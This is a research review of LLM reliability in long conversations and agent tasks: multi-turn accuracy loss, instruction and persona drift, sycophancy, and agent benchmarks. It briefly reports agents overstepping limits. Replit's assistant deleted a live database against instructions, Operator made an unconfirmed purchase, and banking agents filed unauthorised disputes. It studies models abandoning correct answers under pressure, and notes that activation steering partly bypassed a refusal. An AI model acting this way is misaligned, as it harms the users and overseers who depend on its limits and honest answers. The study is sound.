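| Qwen3 14B | 22.4 |

GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o, but its drop was still substantial. Comparing these figures directly with the original 2025 results would be misleading, because GPT-4o lost much less in the newer set-up than in the original experiment, where it lost an average of 28 points over the six tasks.

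Newer models are not always more robust. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 lost about 43 points on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, compared with 33 for the older GPT-4o mini.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models' own replies cause the drop. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. In the snowball problem, the model would see all five of the user's messages but none of its own early guesses.

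This raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.7. The gain of 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.1) is only about a seventh of the average drop for the five models, so most of the loss remained even without the early guesses. Spreading the facts over several messages may explain much of it, but the one-word replies may also contribute, because a conversation full of them is unusual text for a model to continue.

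The average gain was small, but the effects varied widely by task and model. Replacing the replies raised scores by 22.3 points on commands for other software but lowered them by 13.3 on Python functions, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code. It also lowered DeepSeek's average by 14.9 points. In a test on 264 conversations, filler as long as the original replies raised scores by 6.8 points, almost the same as the 6.9 points from the single word, so the effect did not come from shortening the conversation.

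In another experiment, the researchers replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly and let the model continue from there. Among 157 conversations with a right-or-wrong answer, 48% had at least one reply whose replacement turned failure into success.

This figure probably overstates the influence of single replies, because every replacement also gave the model another attempt. Each conversation had about six replacements. If each new attempt had an independent 10% chance of success whatever the edit, at least one of six would succeed 47% of the time. However, luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the researchers repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

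Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, also cast doubt on the importance of early guesses. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using software that tried to detect missing information and make the model ask for it. The models still gave some premature answers, but those conversations succeeded about as often as the others, within 4 percentage points. The models usually revised their answers when the remaining facts arrived.

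### Restating the task

If scattered facts are part of the problem, gathering them in one place should help. Laban and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| How the model got the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One part per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
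| One part per turn, everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One part per turn, earlier parts restated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end closed about half of GPT-4o's gap. The last message then contained the same facts as the list, and GPT-4o scored 90.9% when given the list alone, so the earlier conversation still lowered its score by about 14 points. This method also requires knowing which message will be the last. Restating the earlier parts in every turn avoids that problem, but it closed only 18% of the gap.

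Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new chat. This gathers the facts in one place and removes the model's old replies. The list results support this advice, provided that the model's summary is complete and accurate. A user should check that the summary includes every requirement and none of the model's own assumptions.

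Restating works differently when a system searches for documents before answering, because the restated text also changes the search. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and seven search methods. The questions required facts from several documents. When the systems searched with all the user's messages so far, answer quality fell by 11.7% on average and unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude barely changed.

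Rewording caused most of this loss. On average, the systems did no better with all the clues in one message than with one clue per turn, because repeated searches sometimes found documents a single search missed. Restating the clues could fully restore performance for search methods that first extract names or keywords from the message, but it only partly helped methods that search with the full wording.

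### Telling the model to wait or ask

A developer might instead tell the model not to answer until it has all the facts. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) tested a system prompt telling models to wait until the user had stated every value needed. They also trained the same models to handle instructions given gradually. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K problems.

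| Model | List in one message | One part per turn | With the waiting rule | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 29.4 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 31.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 54.1 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 61.3 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 82.4 |

The rule lowered accuracy in three models and raised it in two. One possible reason for the drops is that some models kept waiting after they had everything they needed. Even without the rule, the models gave no answer by the end of 5% to 22% of conversations, and these counted as failures. The scoring also favours answering early, because it doesn't penalise early wrong answers and each attempt is another chance to be right. Waiting might be more useful in practice, for example to a customer who acts on the first answer.

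Having GPT-4o mini decide when the model had enough information worked even worse, lowering accuracy in all five models.

A rule that tells the model to ask questions may do better than one that tells it to wait, if the user can answer. Kamiński and colleagues tested this with a simulated user who answered questions by revealing the relevant fact. They compared it with restating all the user's messages before the final answer. These are the percentages of conversations that ended in success:

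| Model | No added instruction | Told to ask when unsure | Everything restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76.4 | 75.9 | 83.7 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 59.8 | 81.1 | 82.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50.6 | 45.9 | 63.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 81.1 | 76.6 | 85.6 |

Telling the model to ask questions helped Granite a great deal but none of the others, while restating helped all four. Better timing might not have been enough to make asking work, because the model also has to make good use of the answers. When software made Qwen ask at exactly the turns where information was missing, its success rate was 72.1%, still below its rate with no added instruction.

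### Training the model instead

Chen and colleagues train a model in two stages. In the first, the model learns from example conversations in which it waits or asks for missing details, then answers once it has them all. In the second, the model processes each problem both as a list and as a conversation. Training adjusts its token probabilities for the final answer in the conversation to match those it gives with the list. The model thus learns from its own better performance with the list, so the method doesn't require a stronger model to imitate.

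This recovered 75% to 100% of the gap between the list and the conversation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first stage raised accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%, and the second raised it to 71.7%. After training, the models failed to answer in at most 3.3% of conversations, so they had learned both when to wait and when to answer.

The evidence covers only small models, and the smallest lost 7.6 points on problems given as a list. The models also needed some extra training for database queries and software commands. A developer who can only write prompts cannot use the method. But the method's success shows that much of the loss comes from learned habits, which future models could avoid.

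### Rewriting the user's request

Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between what the user means and how the model interprets it. A user may add a short detail as a correction, while the model treats it as approval of its last answer. When a request is vague, the model guesses what a typical user would want. Liu and colleagues consider this a reasonable result of training models to be helpful, since users tend to dislike constant questions.

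Their remedy is a mediator, an extra model call that reads the conversation and writes out the user's request in full. The assistant then works from that request alone. Another model derives general rules for the mediator by comparing a few failed conversations with complete versions of the same tasks. One rule is that a user who has not explicitly approved a solution is not satisfied with it.

The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. The paper reports 92.7% for GPT-5.2 with whole instructions, but the model's four task scores average 91.1%.

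| Model | Whole | One part per turn | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator closed roughly 60% of the gap for each model. With GPT-4o mini, an ordinary summary of the conversation reached only 54.7%, and a tool that stores and retrieves facts about the user reached 56.5%. Turning the facts into a complete request helped much more than recalling them.

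Joining the user's messages into a list and giving it to the model in a new conversation is simpler, and may work as well or better. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o mini scored 84.4% on the same four tasks when it received all the parts this way. The comparison is not exact, because each part made sense by itself, whereas real users write messages such as "yes, the second one", which are meaningless without the model's previous reply. A mediator can work out what such a message refers to, but it can also misstate a requirement. A developer could first try joining the messages, and add a mediator if too many of them depend on the model's replies.

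Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training cannot close the gap on their own, because the missing information is not in the conversation. This argument does not fit the benchmark, where the user has revealed everything by the last turn and the list shows that these facts are usually enough. Chen and colleagues closed most of the gap by training, without any information about individual users. Liu and colleagues' argument is stronger for real conversations, where a user may never mention an important requirement.

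### Real users

Simulated users let researchers give the same task in different forms thousands of times, but they differ from real users in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The simulated user in the original experiment always provides enough information, never changes its mind and never gives up, so Laban and colleagues think the losses with real users are probably larger. But it also doesn't object when the model makes a wrong assumption, whereas a person who read "three hours" might reply at once that some of the snowballs melt.

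The simulator's own mistakes are a smaller concern. Laban and colleagues checked 200 conversations by hand and found that these mistakes had put the tested model at a disadvantage in about 2% of them.

Chen and colleagues had their simulated user give false values and correct them later. Their trained version of Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in 69.5% of these conversations, compared with 71.0% when the user made no mistakes. The small drop is encouraging, but the test used only 20 problems.

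Long conversations with changing requirements remain hard for newer models. For *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) wrote 209 Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns, based on types of failure they had seen in a real chatbot. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, dozens of turns later, asks for flower recommendations. A good answer must leave out lilies, which are poisonous to cats. GPT-5.5 did best of 22 model configurations, but only 41.1% of its responses met every requirement. The researchers selected difficult dialogues and did not test the same tasks in a single message, so this figure does not show how much of the difficulty comes from spreading a task over many turns.

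*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses questions from real patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. These drops may partly reflect harder follow-up questions.

A developer with logs of real conversations can make a more direct comparison. For each conversation in a sample, someone writes out the complete request as it stood at the end. The model then answers that request several times in a new conversation and several times at the end of the original one. If the model succeeds much more often in the new conversations, the application should gather the user's requirements into one prompt before the model does the work.

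## Keeping instructions, roles and answers stable in a long conversation

Even a model that has all its instructions from the start may follow them less closely as a conversation gets longer. It may also abandon a correct answer because the user objects. These problems need different remedies, because a model should follow a standing rule whatever the user talks about, but should change an answer when the user gives good evidence against it.

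### Measuring drift from an instruction

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One prompt might be "Always reply in French" and the other an instruction to reply joyfully. To measure how well a copy followed its prompt at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the copy answer that instead. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. The test questions were kept out of the conversation so that they could not affect later replies.

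In a set of 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt less and less as the conversations went on. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never received, apparently by picking it up from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 also drifted within eight rounds. Both models date from 2023.

### The attention-decay hypothesis

The system prompt is still in the context when a model drifts, but Li and colleagues suggest that it loses influence because it receives a shrinking share of the model's attention. A transformer has many attention heads, units that fetch information from earlier tokens. Each head assigns a weight to every token so far, and the weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share is the sum of the weights on its tokens. If all weights were equal, a 100-token system prompt would have a share of 10% in a context of 1,000 tokens and 2.5% in a context of 4,000.

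In 12 conversations with Llama 2 7B, the share of one attention head's attention that went to the instruction stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the head had weighted all tokens equally, the share would have declined smoothly with every added token, including the model's own, so length alone does not explain the pattern. In a simplified mathematical model, text that the language model generates stays close to what is already in the context, while text from someone else can introduce new material that competes with the instruction.

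Li and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements show only that attention fell as drift grew. They then tried to reduce drift with split-softmax, a method that increases attention to the system prompt without retraining the model. It gave a better balance between stability and general performance than two alternatives, one of which repeated the system prompt before each user message. This result supports the hypothesis that lost attention causes drift but doesn't settle it, because extra attention could improve compliance even if the drift had another cause. Split-softmax requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

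### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a level rather than continuing to grow, as falling attention to the instruction might lead us to expect. They had three small or medium-sized open models play customers with a goal, such as changing a flight. At each turn, they compared the model's token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and the original goal. They measured the difference as KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

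They then fitted a line relating the change in divergence from one turn to the next to its current value, D:

change = a + bD.

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above −a/b, the level where its average change is zero, and rise when it is below. With a = 10 and b = −0.5, that level is 20, and a divergence of 24 would fall by 2 on average at the next turn. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated level was 20.4. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it to 17.6.

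The reminders helped, but the fitted line is weak evidence that drift stops growing. Random variation also produces a negative b, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one, even if the underlying divergence is slowly rising. Conversations of about ten turns are too short to rule out such a rise. Divergence may also be stable at a level that is unacceptable in practice, such as when a model breaks a rule in every second reply.

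### Six ways of handling a drifting role

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations with newer models and found that drift continued to the end. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6 35B played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The system prompt described someone who either often or only sometimes loses focus, misplaces things and interrupts people.

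After every four turns, all four models rated the latest four messages for 18 symptoms of ADHD, without access to the role description. The total could range from 0 to 54. Under five of the six conditions, software added an instruction during the conversation:

| Added instruction | Timing | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.5 | 7.6 | None |
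| Short reminder of the role | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder of the role | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full role description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full role description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction written for the observed lapse | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The short reminder was an instruction for the model to remember the role in its system prompt and continue in a way that reflected it. On the fixed schedule, the software added an instruction after turns 8, 16 and 24. Without the fixed schedule, it added one whenever the rating had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. Each instruction stayed in the context for only one reply.

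No method eliminated drift. The percentages in the last column cover only the period after turn 8, when the added instructions could first take effect. The ratings had already fallen steeply by then. Over the whole conversation, the average rating fell by 7.7 points with the targeted instructions and 19.9 points with none, so the instructions reduced the decline by 61%, compared with 87% after turn 8. Intervening before turn 8 might help, but the experiment did not test this.

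Waiting for drift had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule and typically led to four or five of the fixed messages instead of three. Repeating the role helped only briefly. On the fixed schedule, the rating rose by an average of 0.8 points between checkpoints when the software repeated the full description in between, and fell by 5.2 when it did not, although the second figure includes the steep early decline. In separate runs, repeating the description five times instead of three hardly changed the total drop (12.8 points instead of 13.1).

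The targeted instructions require a separate monitor because nobody can write them in advance. At each intervention, another copy of DeepSeek received the role description, the last four messages, and a table comparing each symptom's current and first ratings. It wrote two to four sentences telling the acting model which behaviours to show more or less of. An application using this method would need the ratings as well as the monitor.

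Leins and colleagues call for further tests of this method, because the same 18 symptoms were used to guide the corrections and to calculate the score. The acting model may have become better at displaying the listed symptoms without playing the student any more convincingly. The monitor also used the model's first ratings as its target, so it would preserve a portrayal that was wrong from the start. The method combines recent context, detailed ratings, a second model and more specific wording, any of which could explain its success. Testing the monitor without the ratings, and having people judge the results, would help to separate these explanations.

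Some of the decline may not be drift, because the raters saw only four messages at a time, and a student who has already described losing her homework has little reason to mention it again. Ratings of real students' conversations would show how much decline is normal.

### Keeping instructions when old turns are removed

Some applications shorten long conversations by sending the model only the earlier turns that seem relevant to the latest message. This can remove a standing instruction. For example, a rule to begin every reply with the letter O is unrelated to a question about sport, so a search for relevant turns would probably miss it.

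Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, use a small model to identify messages that contain lasting instructions. It should pick out "Keep all future answers under 200 words" but not a request to summarise one article in 200 words. The application then puts the lasting instructions at the start of every prompt. Without this step, the score for following them fell from 8.18 to 1.95. The models were small. The comparison system could also drop the instructions, so the result shows the effect of losing an instruction, not whether the method prevents drift when the instruction is still present.

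### Trained steering compared with prompting

Another way to maintain an instruction is to adjust the model's internal state as it writes. *DIAL* (2026) describes a small trained component that takes an instruction and a strength, α, and makes such an adjustment at every token. During training, the component learns to reproduce these token probabilities:

p(α) ∝ p(without)^(1−α) × p(with)^α.

Here p(without) and p(with) are a token's probabilities without and with the instruction in the prompt, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Setting α to 1 gives the same probabilities as ordinary prompting, and a higher value exaggerates the instruction's effect. Suppose a model is choosing between "thee" and "you", and an instruction to write like Shakespeare raises the probability of "thee" from 0.2 to 0.5. With α = 2, the probability of "thee" becomes 0.8.

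In a ten-turn test, the instruction was to work a particular concept into the replies, and two other models scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed that concept. When the instruction appeared only in the first message, the score fell from 1.44 at the first turn to 0.20 at the tenth, almost the same as the score with no instruction. With steering alone, it fell from 1.55 to 0.69.

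That comparison gives steering an advantage, because steering acts on every token while the instruction appears only once. When the instruction appeared in every user message, the score at the tenth turn was 1.27, well above the result for steering alone. Combining steering with the repeated instruction gave 1.62. Repeating the instruction is therefore the better first choice for a developer who can only write prompts, though the longer conversations with roles suggest that it won't always be enough. Training the component on requests preceded by unrelated conversation made steering much more stable, which suggests that some of its drift came from training on single replies.

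Steering worked less well for precise rules. On a test of instructions that software can check, Gemma 2 9B satisfied every instruction in 72.8% of cases with ordinary prompting, at most 53.8% with steering alone, and up to 77.4% with both. When a particular word had to appear in a particular place, prompting succeeded 89.5% of the time, while steering alone succeeded 10.5% of the time at its strongest setting.

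Steering can also weaken behaviour that a developer wants to keep. Phi-4 refused prompts to play an evil character, but steering partly bypassed the refusal. *DIAL* warns that the method is not a verified safety mechanism. The experiments covered models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the method requires access to a model's internals.

### Abandoning a correct answer

Sticking to an answer becomes harder for a model when the user keeps suggesting alternatives. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, using 17 models and three sets of medical questions. A model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one. In each later message, the user offered another wrong answer and asked the model to keep its choice or switch.

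On MedQA, a set of questions based on the US medical licensing exam, the models averaged 57.4% accuracy when they received all the options at once. Only 41.0% of answers were right at the start and did not change after any suggestion. GPT-5.2 fell only from 90.5% to 89.8%, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 73.6% to 56.3% and Qwen 3 32B from 70.2% to 5.9%. The pressure was fairly mild, since the user never argued or claimed to know better.

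A second test measured whether models could tell good suggestions from bad ones. The model first had to reject a wrong answer by choosing "None of the above". The next message offered either the right answer or another wrong one. The table shows the percentage of suggestions that models accepted on MedQA and on a set of difficult cases from the JAMA medical journals.

| Model | MedQA, wrong | MedQA, right | JAMA, wrong | JAMA, right |
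|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 93.1 | 20.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 92.0 | 53.0 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.5 | 91.8 | 59.7 | 93.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 49.2 | 47.7 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Average of 17 models | 36.3 | 65.7 | 47.7 | 70.6 |

Guo and colleagues report that models accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly identical rates, which they call blind switching. This is true mainly of the smallest models and the three Qwen 3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the others accepted right suggestions considerably more often than wrong ones. GPT-5.2 distinguished between the two well, but it still accepted a fifth of the wrong suggestions on the JAMA cases.

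Blind switching also does not prove that a model is deferring to the user. A model that simply agreed would accept nearly every suggestion, but the three Qwen models accepted about half, as they would if they chose at random. The test also required models to answer directly, without reasoning, which may have put some at a disadvantage.

The models also had trouble sticking with "None of the above" when every option was wrong. On MedQA, they kept that answer to the end in only 25.0% of cases on average, compared with 69.5% for GPT-5.2. The paper concludes that conversation harms this ability more than it harms accuracy. But its single-message baselines for the two measures are identical for all 17 models, which looks like an error, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

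### Repeated challenges without new information

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) used follow-ups that suggested no alternative answer. After asking a multiple-choice question, they sent the same follow-up nine times ("Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong"). On mathematical word problems, "Think again" lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 40.7% to 30.1% at its lowest point. "You are wrong" lowered GPT-4.1 nano's from 31.5% to 19.1%. Repeating the question instead changed Gemini's accuracy by no more than 2.8 points.

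They described the process as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each change depends only on whether the current answer is right. Let p be the probability that a right answer becomes wrong after a challenge, and q the probability that a wrong one becomes right. If accuracy is now A, it will next be

(1 − p)A + q(1 − A),

and over many challenges it approaches q / (p + q).

For example, a model with p = 0.10 and q = 0.05 that starts at 80% accuracy falls to 73% after one challenge and 44% after nine, and eventually approaches 33%. This final level doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so challenges can also raise a very low score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1 nano started at about 10% and gained roughly two points, perhaps because random switching sometimes reached the right answer.

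For "Think again", the formula predicted accuracy after nine challenges to within 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4.1 nano and 3.8 for Gemini. Its long-run forecasts are less certain. It predicts that "Are you sure?" would eventually lower Gemini's accuracy to 25.8%, but the lowest accuracy in the experiment was 36.4%. It also assumes that a model is equally likely to abandon any right answer, although a model is probably less likely to do so when the question is easy.

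These models are now old, but *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Challenges without new information made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. Asking "Are you sure?" is therefore an unreliable way to check an answer. Asking the question again in a new conversation, or checking a source, avoids pressuring the model to change its first answer.

### Revision and capitulation

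A model is sometimes right to change its answer. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier test that counted any change after a user's rebuttal as sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a revision by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. For example, a model can reasonably change its answer when a customer supplies a delivery record that contradicts it, even if the record later proves wrong. The model has much less reason to do so if the customer says only "No, it came on Tuesday", even if the customer is right.

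The scoring instructions in *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical conversations, count a reply as sycophantic only if its central claim moves towards the user's false one. A model can acknowledge the patient's concern and soften its tone without being marked sycophantic, as long as it keeps to the correct position.

Shapira and colleagues tested why models abandon correct answers, using GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took questions that the models had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt attributed the claim to a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, than when it presented the claim as the user's own belief. They also adopted it more often when the prompt gave the source a better record of accuracy.

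The researchers then told the models that only an independent grader would see their answers. The models still followed the user's mistaken belief about as often as when the user would see the answers. A wish to please the user therefore seems to explain little of this behaviour in the test. The models appear to treat an unsupported claim as evidence and give it too much weight.

### Telling the model to hold firm

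This explanation suggests that an instruction to resist the user might also make a model resist good evidence. Shapira and colleagues tested system prompts that told models, in effect, not to change an answer merely because the user disagreed. In some tests, the model had first answered wrongly and was then offered the right answer, so changing its answer would be an improvement. The prompts mentioned only the user, but they also made models less willing to accept answers from credible sources. For the four commercial models, the reduction in yielding to users and the reduction in accepting answers from credible sources had a correlation of 0.87, so they tended to rise and fall together, though they were not necessarily equal in size.

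The models' behaviour without such prompts shows why a developer should measure both. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%, which makes Opus look far more reliable. But when the same suggestion came from a credible source, Opus's rate was only 6 points higher, at 27%, while Sonnet's was 20 points higher, at 98%.

The trade-off may arise because giving in to a user's unsupported claims and accepting corrections from reliable sources depend partly on the same parameters. In an experiment on two small open models, researchers set 1,000 parameters to zero, chosen because they contributed to giving in. The models then gave in less and kept most of their other abilities, but they also responded less to corrections from reliable sources.

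Another kind of prompt may reduce sycophancy better than a plain instruction. In *SWAY* (2026), telling a Llama model not to be sycophantic made it more sycophantic. Asking it to consider how it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite brought its sycophancy score close to zero. The method did not always work, and in one setting it made a Gemma model more sycophantic. *SWAY* also points out that a low score is not enough on its own, because a model that always gives the same answer would score close to zero too.

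To test a prompt that tells the model to hold firm, a developer can collect some questions that the model answers correctly and some that it gets wrong. The developer replies to each answer with a bare objection in one conversation and with relevant evidence, such as a delivery record, in another. The developer should run each conversation several times with and without the prompt. The prompt is worth keeping if the model gives in to fewer bare objections and still changes its answer about as often when the evidence justifies it.

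## Relying on prompted agents for long tasks

A user can ignore a chatbot's reply that breaks an instruction, but an agent that breaks one may already have changed something. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the disasters of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes one the other 1%. Safety also takes more than refusing dangerous requests. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark that examines the project a coding agent leaves behind, also requires agents to preserve existing work and use no more access than they need.

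Early errors persist because each action builds on the results of earlier ones. Sierra, which develops customer-service agents, found that when a voice agent misheard a caller's name or email address, every later step failed.

The prompt also has to cover situations that its author did not foresee. A rule to refund damaged goods, for example, doesn't settle what to do if the customer has already thrown them away. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can build customer-facing agents, and it supplies every rule through the task materials or the simulated client. The paper acknowledges that real requirements are often undocumented or contradict one another.

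### A customer, a policy and a database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve customers of an online shop or an airline. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions the agent cannot see.

In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't do both, she wants to know how much each would save and to go with the larger saving. The agent has to tell her that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, then return only the bottle.

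Afterwards, the agent passes only if software finds that the database matches the one the correct actions would have produced and that the agent's messages contain the two amounts. An agent could still break the policy and pass, for example by returning the bottle without asking Davis to confirm.

In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8, the probability of passing a task on all eight attempts, was about 25%. The simulated customer's messages varied between attempts, so this figure reflects robustness to rewording as well as repeatability. If its chance of passing had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have passed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely, so much of the variation in its results came from differences between tasks.

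According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. Sierra has since corrected many tasks.

Chance also affects whether an agent completes a task. The successor τ²-bench adds telecom support, where only the customer can take some of the necessary actions (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested three models on 200 τ²-bench tasks, running each model 50 times per task. GPT-5 mini succeeded on some runs and failed on others for 123 tasks, as did DeepSeek V3.2 for 94. The researchers had screened the tasks with another model, so these shares may not hold for the whole benchmark.

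### Newer models on a harder benchmark

Leading models now routinely pass over 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks in a single attempt. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes a harder set of tasks, τ-Banking, released in March 2026. The agent has to find the bank's rules and procedures among 698 documents. The average task draws on about 19 of these documents and takes 9.5 tool calls.

| Model | Passed on one attempt (%) | Passed on all four attempts (%) |
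|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.4 | 20.6 |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the probability that a model that has passed a task once will also pass the next three attempts. This rose from 36% to 55%, so GPT-5.5 was more consistent as well as more accurate. Some of the improvement may come from the test setup, because Sierra ran GPT-5.5 at a higher effort level and let it choose among several search tools.

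Search was only part of the difficulty. When Sierra gave the agents the relevant documents directly, the best score was still only about 40%. Many models also completed the required actions and then took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the task called only for a replacement card.

Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists higher scores for newer models, led by Qwen3.8 Max with 51.3%, Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The list does not show how consistently these models pass the same task over repeated attempts.

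### Repeating a task on a computer

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, investigated why agents produce inconsistent results. They used OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. An agent based on GPT-5 passed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. On roughly 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

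Random choice of tokens explained only part of this. The team ran three smaller models at temperature 0 with software that prevents other requests from affecting the calculations. The share of tasks passed on all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. All three models still passed some tasks on only some attempts, probably because the computer did not behave identically each time. In a separate test, cosmetic changes to the computer environment lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's share from 61.2% to 55.7%.

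Clearer instructions helped more. The team rewrote each task to state what the scoring program would check, without giving away the solution. In other tests, they kept the original instructions but let the agent retry up to five times after a failure, either with no explanation or with feedback on what had gone wrong. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed three times out of three.

| Model | Original | Clearer instructions | Retries without explanation | Retries with feedback |
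|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4 | 57.6 | 55.7 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 70.6 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 49.6 | 63.4 |

Rewriting the instructions added missing requirements, so the gains do not show that phrasing alone matters. The choice of model made a larger difference. Sonnet led Kimi by 25.5 points with the original instructions, and clarifying them added at most 12.2 points for any model. Retries, like Reflexion, need an outside check for failure and a task that can safely restart.

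### Longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open models 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. They scored each agent by the share of subtasks it completed, weighted by importance. On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for the shortest to 0.44 for the longest. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

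Length alone does not explain the decline. The short software tasks included fixing a single function, while the longest included converting a program to a newer version of Python, where one mistake can break many other parts. The score measures how much work agents finish on average, so it is weak evidence of whether they finish the same work every time.

Adding software that kept a memory of earlier steps lowered the scores on long tasks or left them unchanged for all ten models. Khanal and colleagues also report that the strongest models had "meltdowns" most often, in up to 19% of runs. They detected these from a sudden rise in the variety of tools used over five steps. This measure could count a sensible change of approach as a meltdown, and it would miss an agent stuck repeating one action.

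### Stopping when the evidence requires it

Sometimes an agent should not finish the task as planned. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 tasks based mainly on industrial quality control. For example, an engineer checks the measuring gauge before analysing variation in a product. If the gauge accounts for more than 30% of the variation, the later analysis is invalid.

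The benchmark pairs two versions of the same step that differ only in their data, so that the agent should continue in one and stop or change course in the other. Models made the right choice in 92% of the cases where they should have continued and 19% of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course.

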